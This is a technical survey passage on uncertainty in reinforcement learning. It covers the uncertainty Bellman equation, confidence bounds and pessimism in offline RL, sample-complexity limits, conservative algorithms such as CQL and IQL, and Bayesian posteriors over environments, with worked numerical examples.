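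The bound can be very loose. The learner that estimated the breakage probability at 1/7, after five fast steps without a breakage, has a posterior variance of 1.24 for the value of taking one more fast step and then running slowly. The largest possible return is 20, from earning 2 forever, and setting Q_max to 20 gives a bound of 0.81 × 400 × 0.125 = 40.5. The bound corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.4, while the true one is 1.1. Much of the excess comes from step 3, because a breakage changes the next value by only 10, the value of slow running. If the next state had the same value whether or not the machine broke, the true variance would be zero and the bound would still be 40.5.

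### Why a visit count is not enough

O'Donoghue and colleagues show that, under common choices of prior, the local uncertainty is at most a constant divided by the number of times the learner has tried the action. Visit counts are therefore a reasonable measure of local uncertainty, and many exploration methods use them alone.

A familiar action can lead to an unfamiliar state. Suppose 10,000 records show that a certain corridor leads to the gamble, but only two records, both wins, show the gamble itself. Judged by its count alone, the corridor is almost perfectly known, but the value of entering it depends on the gamble's odds. With a uniform prior on those odds and γ = 0.9, that value has a posterior standard deviation of about 1.7. The recursion propagates this uncertainty from the gamble back to the corridor.

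Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, add that a learned value can be uncertain even with a perfect model of the environment. A board-game program may have the exact rules but a value network that was never trained on positions like the current one. They use the uncertainty Bellman equation to estimate the uncertainty at positions where the search stops, then propagate it back through the search. Because the estimate of u may also be unreliable outside the training data, they raise it for unfamiliar states and actions. The same problem arises in offline learning whenever a neural network has to estimate u for an action that is missing from the data.

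A learner could instead give every step a bonus proportional to its local standard deviation and sum these bonuses. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this can overstate uncertainty, using a choice between two actions. One action gives a single reward with variance σ², and the other starts a chain of H steps, each with a reward of variance σ²/H. After n tries of each action, both values have a posterior variance of σ²/n. Adding variances along the chain gives this correct value, but adding standard deviations gives a total standard deviation of σ√(H/n), which is too large by a factor of √H.

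With ten steps, the long route gets about three times the bonus it should, and the learner must try it ten times as often as the short one to make the two bonuses equal. In simulations of this case where the short route was better, an agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation learned this quickly, while an agent with step-by-step bonuses took much longer. An offline learner that subtracted such bonuses as penalties would be too reluctant to choose long routes.

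O'Donoghue and colleagues also added an output to DQN, a standard deep Q-learning program, to learn u alongside the Q-values. The program chose actions after adding random noise to each Q-value in proportion to √u. Across 57 Atari games, the better of two versions had a median score of 126% of a human expert's, compared with 79% for ordinary DQN and 77% for DQN with a bonus based on local uncertainty alone. Atari games break several of the assumptions in the derivation, and they call the algorithm a heuristic. The scores are good evidence that using u helps exploration, but they do not show that u is close to the real posterior variance.

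### The exact equation and a small example

Zhou and colleagues tightened the bound in 2020 by using the average value of each next state in place of Q_max. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, then found a recursion that gives the posterior variance exactly, under the same kind of assumptions. For known rewards, it is

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² Σ π(a | s) T̄(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

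u(s) = Var[V̄(s′)] − E[Var(V̂(s′))]

Here V̄ is the posterior mean of the value, and u(s) is a local term that replaces ν. In the first part of u(s), the next state follows the averaged probabilities T̄, so the variance comes from both chance and ignorance. The second part is the variance due to chance within each possible environment, averaged over the posterior. If rewards are also unknown, the variance of the mean reward is an extra term.

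Luis and colleagues illustrate the equation with a toy process that has two unknown probabilities, δ and β. The undiscounted version below reproduces their numbers. From s₀, the process moves to s₂ with probability δ and otherwise ends with no reward. From s₂, it yields a reward of 100 with probability β and otherwise 0. The learner's belief distribution gives equal probability to the four combinations of δ = 0.7 or 0.6 and β = 0.5 or 0.4.

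| δ | β | Value of s₂ | Value of s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 40 | 24 |

The value of s₂ has a mean of 45 and a variance of 25. The correct mean and variance for the value of s₀ are 29.25 and 15.7.

The bound by Zhou and colleagues gives a variance of 21.3, which is 36% above the correct value of 15.7. Doubt about δ contributes 45² × 0.0025, or about 5.06. Doubt about β contributes the variance at s₂ times the average probability of reaching s₂, which is 0.65 × 25 = 16.25. This second contribution is too large because an error of 1 in the estimate for s₂ changes the estimate for s₀ by only about 0.65, so the variance of 25 should be multiplied by 0.65², giving 10.56. Adding 0.06 for the interaction between the two doubts brings the total to 15.7. The exact equation also uses the weight of 0.65, but adds a local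 term of −0.56 at s₀ to correct for it. O'Donoghue and colleagues' original bound, with Q_max = 100, would be about 176.

A weight of 0.65 is correct in the recursion for chance because a single episode either reaches s₂, and is then exposed to all the randomness there, or never reaches it. The recursion for ignorance needs a correction because a value averages over both possibilities, which reduces the effect of any error in the estimate for s₂.

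In this example, chance contributes a variance of about 2,054 to the return from s₀, while ignorance contributes 15.7. A learner that explored wherever the total variance was high would mostly be responding to the randomness of the payout.

In tests where the learner kept interacting with the environment, the exact equation led to better exploration than the bound. One test, DeepSea, is a grid in which the only large reward lies at the end of an unbroken series of moves to the right, each of which carries a small penalty. The learner using the exact equation found the reward soonest on average and lost the least reward overall. The equation's assumptions did not hold perfectly even in these small problems, and the computed variance could be negative, so Luis and colleagues had to set a minimum value for the local term.

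### Errors that states share

The independence assumption matters more than the looseness of the bounds. In the chain of H steps, variances add because the errors in the reward estimates are independent. If all the rewards instead came from one badly calibrated sensor, the errors would have the same sign and the standard deviations would add. The bonus that was √H times too large under independence would then be exactly right.

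The same thing happens whenever a policy returns to a state. Luis and colleagues treat the rule against repeated states as harmless because one can make a separate copy of each state for each time step, but the copies of the working machine all have the same unknown probability of breaking. After five fast steps without a breakage, the value of running fast forever has a true posterior variance of 19.5. If we treat the copies as independent, the "exact" equation gives 2.4 and the bound by Zhou and colleagues gives 3.1, so it is no longer an upper bound. O'Donoghue and colleagues' version gives about 132, and stays above the true variance only because it is so loose.

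Underestimating uncertainty is the more dangerous error for an offline learner, because a penalty based on 2.4 would be far too small. Neural networks add more of this sharing, because one set of weights produces the estimates for every state. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that this sharing violates the independence assumption.

Shared errors can also make a decision easier. If two actions lead to the same poorly known state, both values are uncertain, but the difference between them may be almost certain, and the choice depends only on that difference. O'Donoghue and colleagues' approximate posterior treats the values of different actions as independent, so it cannot represent this correlation.

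### Estimating both kinds together

A risk-averse user needs separate estimates of uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to ignorance, and several algorithms base both estimates on a learned distribution of returns. Clements and co-authors proposed one of these algorithms, UA-DQN, in 2019. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as quantile learning with two additional networks for assessing uncertainty.

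Suppose one network in such a pair predicts a lower quantile of 0 and an upper quantile of 10, and the other predicts 4 and 14. The gap of 10 within each network's predictions reflects chance, and the gap of 4 between the networks reflects ignorance. This works only if the networks disagree where data are scarce. Two networks trained on the same two winning plays could both predict 10 for both quantiles, showing no uncertainty of either kind. *Diverse projection ensembles* encourages disagreement by giving the networks different ways of representing the distribution, such as fixed atoms in one and movable quantiles in the other, so that they generalise differently.

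Stutts and colleagues criticize UA-DQN for relying on redundant networks and random sampling, and obtain both estimates from a single network. They measure chance by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the predicted return, and ignorance by the uncertainty in the network's estimates of those percentiles. When choosing an action, their algorithm can subtract a multiple of the chance estimate, and it explores in proportion to the ignorance estimate. On MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, it learned faster and scored higher than similar methods.

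Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, argue against adding uncertainty from ignorance to uncertainty from chance. Only ignorance shrinks during training, so a weighted sum increasingly reflects chance. They instead maintain a probability distribution over the parameters of the return distribution and choose the action with the highest mean minus variance. In two Atari games and a highway-driving simulator, their method collected more reward than methods based on ignorance alone, chance alone or a sum of the two. The method that tracked only ignorance did especially badly at driving.

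A decision rule that subtracts the variance of the reward from its mean can reject an option that is never worse than the alternative. A gamble with equally likely rewards of 5 and 15 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 25, so it scores −15 and loses to a guaranteed 5, even though it never yields less than 5. Changing the units of the reward can also change the ranking, because the mean grows in proportion to the scale while the variance grows with its square.

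These algorithms all learned through continued play. An offline learner can be averse to both kinds of uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a possible environment from the posterior and simulating a return in it, then taking the CVaR of the pooled returns. After two wins on the gamble, a learner that began with a uniform prior puts the probability of winning at 3/4, so each pooled return is 10 with that probability. The worst half of these returns averages 5, no better than the sure reward, whereas the distribution fitted directly to the data had a CVaR of 10.

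Each simulation has to use the same environment from start to finish. For 100 plays of the gamble, drawing the odds once per simulation gives the total a standard deviation of 197, while redrawing them for every play gives 43 because errors in the odds then cancel across plays like independent chance variation.

*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) applies this principle in QU-SAC, an algorithm that can learn offline or while still interacting with the environment. QU-SAC trains several models of the environment and, for each model, a Q-function that learns only from experience simulated by that model. Offline, it penalises the estimated standard deviation due to ignorance but not the variation due to chance, which suits a user who cares only about the average return.

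The exact equation proved hard to use with neural networks. Its local term depends on how much the average value differs between the next states that the models predict, so it is tiny where the average is nearly flat, even if the individual Q-functions disagree strongly. Typical values were around 0.001, too small to train on reliably. Luis and colleagues therefore replaced the local term with the variance among the Q-functions, which is larger and takes less computation, but the equation is then no longer exact.

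On twelve D4RL datasets for simulated robots, QU-SAC averaged 70.4 with the uncertainty penalty alone. Taking the lower of two Q-values as a second safeguard gave an average of 70.2, so the penalty seems to have been enough by itself. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, CBOP, averaged 79.3. The simulators' physics is deterministic, so the scores cannot show what a penalty for randomness in the environment would have added.

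## Confidence bounds and pessimism

The penalties in the previous section came from a posterior, so their size depended on a prior. Confidence bounds need no prior because they come from theorems about how far a sample average can differ from the true mean. They hold with a stated probability whatever that mean is.

### A lower bound for one action

Suppose a dataset contains n independent rewards for an action, all between 0 and 1. Their average is μ̂, and the true mean μ is unknown. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average is too high by t or more:

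P(μ̂ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the failure probability that the user accepts, and solving for t gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ μ̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This is the *lower confidence bound*. Adding the margin instead of subtracting it gives an upper bound. With δ = 0.05, the bounds for a familiar action and a rare one are:

| Action | Trials | Average reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
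|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Rare | 2 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 1 |

A pessimistic agent chooses the familiar action, while an agent that goes by the highest average or the highest upper bound chooses the rare one. The rare action would need six trials, all with a reward of 1, before the pessimistic agent chose it.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution on [0, 1], so its margin is often wider than necessary. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, the exact lower bound after two successes is 0.22, because an action with that success rate succeeds twice in a row 5% of the time. The margin must also grow with the number of actions, since each bound has a chance of failing. Dividing δ by the number of actions keeps the total chance of failure below δ. With 1,000 actions, this widens the familiar action's margin from 0.12 to 0.22.

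Choosing the highest lower bound comes with a guarantee. Let bᵢ be the margin for action i, and suppose that every true mean is within its margin of the average. If pessimism chooses action i and the best action is a\*, then:

1. The true mean of i is at least its lower bound, μ̂ᵢ − bᵢ.
2. That lower bound is at least as high as the one for a\*, or pessimism would have chosen a\*.
3. The lower bound for a\* is at most 2b below its true mean, where b is the margin for a\*.

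The loss from choosing i is therefore at most 2b. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this argument in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and describe it as folklore. The bound does not depend on the margins of the other actions, so a thousand barely tested alternatives do no harm except to widen the margins slightly. If the familiar action in the table is the best, pessimism can lose at most 0.24. If the rare action is the best, the bound is 1.73, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

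### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this reasoning to a sequence of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h it computes

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = r̂ₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ T̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) − Γₕ(s, a)

where r̂ and T̂ are estimates from the data and Γ is the penalty. It limits the result to the range from 0 to H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay. The policy takes the action with the highest Q̂ₕ, which becomes V̂ₕ(s), and the algorithm moves to the step before.

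The penalty has to be at least as large as the error in a single step. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the following must hold for all states, actions and steps at once:

|r̂ₕ + Σ T̂ₕ V̂ₕ₊₁ − (rₕ + Σ Tₕ V̂ₕ₊₁)| ≤ Γₕ(s, a)

Both sides of the difference use the learner's own V̂ₕ₊₁, so Γₕ doesn't have to account for errors at later steps. Those steps have penalties of their own. If the condition holds, the learned policy's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

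2 Σₕ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

where the expectation follows the path of the optimal policy, not the learned one.

To prove this, Jin and colleagues define ι as the true one-step value, rₕ + Σ Tₕ V̂ₕ₊₁, minus Q̂ₕ. The loss is at most the sum of ι along the optimal policy's path minus its sum along the learned policy's path. Without a penalty, the second sum tends to be negative because the learner picks actions whose values it has overestimated, and subtracting a negative sum raises the bound. A valid penalty keeps ι between 0 and 2Γ everywhere, so the learned path adds nothing to the bound and the optimal path adds at most 2Γ per step.

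For the machine that breaks on a fifth of fast steps, five fast steps without a breakage give a 95% lower bound of 0.45 on the probability of surviving a fast step. If there are enough data on slow running to settle its value at 10, one fast step followed by slow running has a pessimistic value of 2 + 0.9 × 0.45 × 10, or about 6.1. This is below 10, so the pessimistic learner keeps running slowly, whereas Q-learning's estimate for fast running rose to a false value of 20. The pessimistic learner would need 122 fast steps in a row without a breakage before it switched to running fast.

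When a table can list every state and action, the penalty can be computed directly from the number of records, n. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a constant times H log(HSA/δ)/√n, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The factor H appears because the value of the next state can be as large as H.

Larger problems need a penalty that carries over from one action to another. Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by a list of d known features, φ(s, a), and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in these features. Their penalty is

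Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records, plus the identity matrix. Suppose there are 100 records with features (1, 0) and 100 with features (0, 1). An action with features (0.8, 0.6) then has a penalty of about 0.1β, the same as the recorded actions, although nobody has ever tried it. This is justified only if the environment really is linear.

Jin and colleagues also proved that their guarantee is close to the best possible. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the expected loss is at least a constant times the sum of √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) along the optimal path. Their guarantee is larger than this lower bound by a factor of β, which grows in proportion to dH, ignoring logarithmic factors.

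### Concentrability and the amount of data

The *concentrability coefficient* turns data coverage into a number. For the optimal policy, it is

C\* = max d\*(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d\*(s, a) is the share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, μ(s, a) is the share of the dataset with that state and action, and the maximum is over all states and actions. If the data come from the optimal policy itself, C\* is 1. If a hospital gave a new drug to 1% of patients of every kind, and the best policy is to give it to everyone, C\* is 100 for a single decision. It can be far larger for a sequence. When only one sequence of ten two-way choices leads to success and the behaviour policy chose at random, just one record in 1,024 at the tenth step lies on the right path.

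An older, stricter requirement limits this ratio for every policy, so the data must cover every state that any policy could reach. Pessimism doesn't need this coverage because its guarantee depends only on the penalties along the optimal policy's path. It undervalues actions elsewhere that have few records, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee because the optimal policy never takes them.

The comparison policy need not be optimal either. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves its guarantees against any deterministic policy with a finite coefficient. If the data miss the best treatment plan but cover the second best, a pessimistic learner can still perform almost as well as the second best. It can also outperform the doctors who produced the data if they tried the better treatments often enough.

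*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) determines how much data a tabular problem requires. The table gives the number of recorded transitions needed to come within ε of the best expected return, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Discounted | H steps |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods with Hoeffding penalties | SC\*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) | H⁶SC\*/ε² |
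| Li and colleagues, with Bernstein penalties | SC\*/((1 − γ)³ε²) | H⁴SC\*/ε² |
| Minimum for any algorithm | SC\*/((1 − γ)³ε²) | H⁴SC\*/ε² |

Li and colleagues state their results with a slightly smaller coefficient, which caps d\*(s, a) at 1/S. In every row, the data requirement grows steeply with the horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000 with Bernstein penalties and by 100,000 with Hoeffding penalties.

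A Hoeffding penalty uses the full range of possible values for the next state, while a Bernstein penalty uses their estimated variance. The variances added at each step sum to the variance of the whole return, which is at most of order H², so the variance cannot be high at every step. Total penalties therefore grow as H^1.5 instead of H², which reduces the data needed by a factor of H. In the discounted case, Li and colleagues removed another such factor by reusing all the records in every pass of value iteration, where the earlier analysis had split them into batches.

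An earlier algorithm that used a more complicated technique matched the H⁴ rate, but only for datasets larger than about H⁹SC\*, which is a billion times SC\* for a horizon of ten steps. Li and colleagues' result has no such threshold, so it is relevant to small datasets.

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a rate of about SAH³/ε² episodes for a learner that can explore freely, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions, since each episode contains H transitions. The offline rate is the same with C\* in place of the number of actions A. With ten actions, offline learning needs a fifth as much data as exploration when C\* = 2, and about a hundred times as much when C\* = 1,024. If C\* is infinite, for example because the best drug never appears in the records, Steier notes that no method can guarantee consistent improvement without further assumptions.

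### Problems that no algorithm can solve efficiently

The tabular rates grow with the number of states, which makes them too large to be useful for images or continuous sensor readings. Practical systems instead assume a simple form for the Q-function and fit it to the data. This works well in ordinary regression. If the target is linear in d features and the data cover every direction of feature space, the amount of data needed grows only modestly with d.

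Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that the same two assumptions are not enough for sequential problems. Even if every policy's Q-function is linear in the known features, and the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible, estimating a policy's value can require on the order of (d/2)^H samples. The proof builds a problem in which a tiny error grows at every step:

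1. Write m for d/2. Each step has m ordinary states and one special state. The data contain only the ordinary ones.
2. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by √m. Because Q is linear and the ordinary states all have the same value for the relevant action, the special state is worth √m times as much as an ordinary one.
3. That action leads from an ordinary state to the special state of the next step. An ordinary state is therefore worth as much as the next special state, and values grow by a factor of √m with each step back from the end.
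4. At the last step, ordinary states pay 1 or −1. The mean payment is either exactly 0 or m^(−H/2). Every other reward in the data is 0.
5. The policy starts in the first special state, so its value is 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

To tell the two cases apart, a learner must distinguish a fair coin from one with a bias of m^(−H/2), which takes about m^H flips. That is about a million samples with eight features and ten steps, and about a trillion with twenty steps.

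This limits uncertainty estimates as well as value estimates. Until the learner has that many samples, a valid interval for the policy's value has to include both 0 and 1. The linear penalty of Jin and colleagues would be far too small here, because it would be no larger at the special state than at the ordinary ones. Their theorem does not apply, since the transitions are not linear in the features. If they were, the special state would have to lead to its successor with probability √m, which is more than 1.

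*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) studies a setting without noise. The learner sees the exact reward and transition probabilities for every state and action in its dataset, and someone who knows the whole class of possible problems chooses that dataset in advance. With a discount factor γ and d linear features, the dataset may still need about (1/(1 − γ))^d entries, which is ten billion for γ = 0.9 and ten features.

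The difficulty comes from the Bellman equation, which relates one unknown value to another. Suppose an action has a single feature equal to 0.9, earns nothing, and leads to an action with feature 1. With γ = 0.9 and Q equal to θ times the feature, the equation reads 0.9θ = 0 + 0.9θ. This holds for every θ, so the observation gives no information about θ, however precise it is. In Zanette's problems, the informative actions lie in a tiny region of feature space. A learner that chooses each trial using earlier results finds some of these regions easily, but a dataset fixed in advance almost always misses them.

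In the problem that Wang and colleagues built, the data omit the special states, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite. Their result left open whether data covering every policy would be enough. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved Chen and Jiang's 2019 conjecture that it would not. In their problem, the coefficient is at most 16 for every policy and the learner knows that the true Q-function is one of two candidates, but the number of samples needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

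Here the difficulty comes from data on states that no policy can reach. The learner chooses between a known payoff and entering a random state from a hidden group, whose members all lead to a win with the same probability, either 1/4 or 1/2. The dataset mixes this group with unreachable states that never lead to a win. Wins follow 1/8 of the records in this mixed data whether half the states belong to the group and lead to a win a quarter of the time, or a quarter belong and lead to a win half the time. The frequencies of the other outcomes match too, so only repeated observations of the same states can help distinguish the two cases, and those are rare when there are many states.

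A stronger assumption called *completeness* avoids both this problem and the one from Wang and colleagues. It requires that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the learner's class gives another function in the class. Foster and colleagues point out that adding a single function to the class can break this property, so a more flexible network does not necessarily help. Steier adds that practitioners can rarely check completeness.

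### Whether pessimism is the best rule

Xiao and colleagues questioned whether theory favours pessimism. They studied a single decision with fixed data and considered every rule that picks the action with the highest value of μ̂ + α/√n, where μ̂ is the action's average reward and n is its number of trials. The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, uses the plain average when α is zero, and is optimistic when α is positive. For any α within the usual confidence margin, the worst-case loss is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible. In the worst case, the best action is the one with the fewest trials, and no rule can identify it reliably.

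They also showed that for any algorithm, there are problems on which it loses arbitrarily many times more than some other algorithm with a good worst case. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has many trials. Optimism does well if all the bad actions have many trials, because then only a good action can have a high upper bound. In simulations with 100 actions, pessimism did better when the behaviour policy favoured the best or tenth-best action, and optimism did better when the policy had rarely chosen the best ones.

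Xiao and colleagues defend pessimism partly on the grounds that the conditions for optimism are harder to meet. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have many trials and the rest have one each, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With only two actions, the figure is 50%. Pessimism probably does better on real records than in this random setup, because doctors and drivers usually avoid actions they believe to be bad.

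The other reply is to judge a rule relative to the difficulty of the problem, by dividing its loss by the error in estimating the best action's value. Pessimism's ratio stays within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, while the ratios for optimism and the plain average can grow without limit. However, this criterion gives less weight to losses when the best action has few trials, which is where pessimism fails, so the result describes pessimism's strengths more than it proves that everyone should prefer it.

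The rates in terms of C\* are similarly limited to problems where the data cover the best policy. Within that class the rules do differ. Suppose the best action has an average reward of 0.6 and accounts for all but one of the records. The other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Pessimism never chooses the worse action, and optimism always does. Picking the action with the higher observed average chooses the worse one 30% of the time, however large the dataset, because its single trial may have been lucky.

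A user who believes the records contain mostly bad actions has a reason to reject pessimism. Someone with a prior can also choose the action with the highest expected reward under the posterior. In the first example, if rewards are 0 or 1 and the prior is uniform, that is the rare action, with an expected reward of 0.75 compared with 0.60 for the other action.

### Caution without an uncertainty estimate

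Many widely used offline algorithms are cautious without computing a confidence bound. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026) divides them into methods that lower the values of unfamiliar actions and methods that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar and co-authors introduced in 2020, belongs to the first group. While fitting the temporal-difference target, it also pushes down the Q-values of actions from some distribution ρ, usually based on the learned policy, and pushes up those of recorded actions. For a single decision with ρ held fixed, the result is

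Q(a) = μ̂(a) − α(ρ(a)/p(a) − 1)

where p(a) is the action's share of the records and α sets the strength. Take the familiar and rare actions from the start of this section, with α = 0.1 and ρ split equally between them. Their values become 0.65 and −1.45, so CQL agrees with the lower confidence bound. But the penalty depends on the share of records and not on their number. With a million trials of the familiar action and 20,000 of the rare one, and the same averages, the values would not change. CQL would still prefer the action that pays 0.6, although the data would leave almost no doubt that the other pays 1.

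Implicit Q-learning (IQL; Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It estimates V(s) from the recorded actions alone, using a squared loss that weights errors by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below it. If the recorded actions in a state have values of 0 and 10 equally often, τ = 0.5 gives V = 5 and τ = 0.9 gives V = 9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. The temporal-difference target is r + γV(s′), with no maximum over possible actions.

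IQL trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)). In the two-action example, if Q equals the average reward, the policy takes the rare action 6% of the time with β = 3 and 52% of the time with β = 10. The policy's caution depends on how often the behaviour policy took each action and on β, which has to be tuned.

Behaviour-regularised methods penalise the learned policy for its distance from the behaviour policy. ReBRAC (Tarasov et al., 2023) subtracts the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, both when improving the policy and when computing the temporal-difference target, with a separate coefficient for each. This distance is a poor measure of uncertainty when data are limited. The penalty is almost zero for an action close to a single recorded action that happened to turn out well, and large for a distant action even if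 its effects are easy to predict.

Some recent methods put an uncertainty estimate back into these algorithms. Zhou and colleagues vary CQL's α using a score for how closely an action resembles the data, so familiar actions get a weaker penalty. Making α proportional to one minus the score was too weak because most scores were high, so they used a steeper curve.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) computes a lower bound from the two Q-functions that many algorithms already train. The bound is the average of their two values minus β times half the difference, and the method shifts the policy's action a short way in the direction that raises the bound. With β = 1, which the paper uses throughout, the bound is the lower of the two values. Unlike Hoeffding's bound, it has no guaranteed probability of holding, and the penalty disappears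 if both networks fit the same lucky trials.

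## Posteriors over possible environments

Bayesian reinforcement learning assigns a probability to every possible environment, whereas confidence bounds only separate the plausible environments from the implausible ones. These probabilities let a learner weigh an unlikely disaster against a likely gain. The method requires a prior, which matters most where data are scarcest.

### Updating a belief by counting

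When a table can list all the states, the usual posterior for transition probabilities is a *Dirichlet distribution*. Take one state and action with K possible next states, and let θᵢ be the unknown probability of moving to the i-th. The prior has a positive number αᵢ for each next state, and its density is

p(θ) ∝ θ₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × θ_K^(α_K − 1)

If the dataset contains nᵢ moves to the i-th state, the probability of those records is proportional to θ₁^n₁ × … × θ_K^n_K. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, which adds the exponents. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution, with αᵢ + nᵢ in place of αᵢ. The αᵢ act like counts of imaginary earlier moves, and the expected value of θᵢ is the i-th state's share of all moves, real and imaginary.

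Suppose the machine from earlier sections can be working, jammed or broken after a fast step. In five recorded fast steps, it kept working four times and jammed once.

| Next state | Prior count | Records | Posterior count | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.625 |
| Jammed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Broken | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

The probability of breakage has a posterior standard deviation of 0.11. After 50 fast steps with eight jams and two breakages, its expected value would be 0.057 and its standard deviation 0.031.

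With only five records, the estimate for breakage comes entirely from the prior. Prior counts of 0.1 instead of 1 would give 1.9%, and prior counts of 10 would give 29%. A prior that looks neutral can also be absurd in a large problem. With 1,000 possible next states and a prior count of 1 for each, five records leave 99% of the probability on states that never followed the action. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) suggest sharing one Dirichlet distribution among all states when an action has similar effects everywhere, as in many navigation tasks. This reduced the number of trials needed in their tests.

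### Planning with a belief

A learner that will see more outcomes after deployment can plan for what it will learn from them. The *Bayes-adaptive* problem, which Duff set out in a 2002 thesis, does this by making the belief b part of the state:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [r_b(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P_b(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′)]

Here r_b and P_b are the reward and transition probabilities averaged over the belief, and b′ is the belief after the new observation. An action can now be valuable because of what its outcome would reveal.

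Suppose a doctor will treat 100 similar patients one after another. The familiar drug works half the time, and the untried drug's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One plan is to give the untried drug to the first ten patients, then continue with it only if at least six recover. Averaged over the prior, this plan yields 60.2 recoveries. Always giving the familiar drug yields 50, and a doctor who knew the true rate in advance would average 62.5.

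Each drug has an expected success rate of one half, so a policy that ignores past results cannot do better than 50 on average, however it mixes the two drugs. The best treatment for the eleventh patient depends on the first ten results because they carry information about the drugs, even though the state is the same every time and nothing about the patients is hidden.

Ghosh and co-authors described the same problem as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. In the epistemic version, the full state is a pair (s, m), where m is the environment itself. At the start of each episode, the process draws m from the posterior given the dataset, and m then stays fixed. The agent sees s but not m, so it has to infer m from the history h of the episode. Ni and colleagues, in their position paper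 on adaptive policies, write the inference as

P(m | D, h) ∝ P(m | D) × P(h | m, D)

The posterior from the offline data, P(m | D), serves as the prior for deployment. A neural network with memory can learn to act on updates to this prior without computing them explicitly, if it trains on many environments drawn from P(m | D).

Exact planning is rarely feasible. Even the example with 100 patients and one untried drug has 5,151 possible pairs of success and failure counts, and the number grows rapidly with more states and actions. A faster approximation solves the average environment, with transition probabilities P_b, as if the belief would never change, so it ignores the value of information. The two drugs are equally good in the average environment, so the approximation gives no reason to test the new one.

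### Choosing a few new trials

*Posterior sampling* is a simple way to explore without full Bayes-adaptive planning. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one environment from its posterior and finds the best policy for that environment. It follows this policy for the episode, then updates the posterior with the results.

In the drug example, with a new draw for each patient, the first draw favours the untried drug half the time. After three failures, the chance that a draw favours it falls to 1 in 16, and after three successes it rises to 15 in 16. Exploration therefore fades as evidence accumulates. However, posterior sampling does not account for how many trials remain. If the familiar drug worked 55% of the time, a doctor who had never tested the new drug would still give it to the last patient with probability 0.45, even though no later patient could benefit from the result.

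EUBRL, Ma and Lee's algorithm, solves the average environment but changes its rewards to encourage exploration. Most bonus methods add the uncertainty to the estimated reward, which keeps a poor reward estimate at full strength. EUBRL takes a weighted average of the two:

reward = (1 − P_U) × r_b + P_U × E_b, where P_U = E_b/E_max

E_b is the epistemic uncertainty about the action's reward and next state, and E_max is its largest possible value. Suppose E_max = 1 and E_b = 0.8. An estimated reward of 0.1 then becomes 0.66, and one of 0.9 becomes 0.82, so a lucky or unlucky first trial makes little difference. Once E_b has fallen to 0.1, the same estimates become 0.10 and 0.82.

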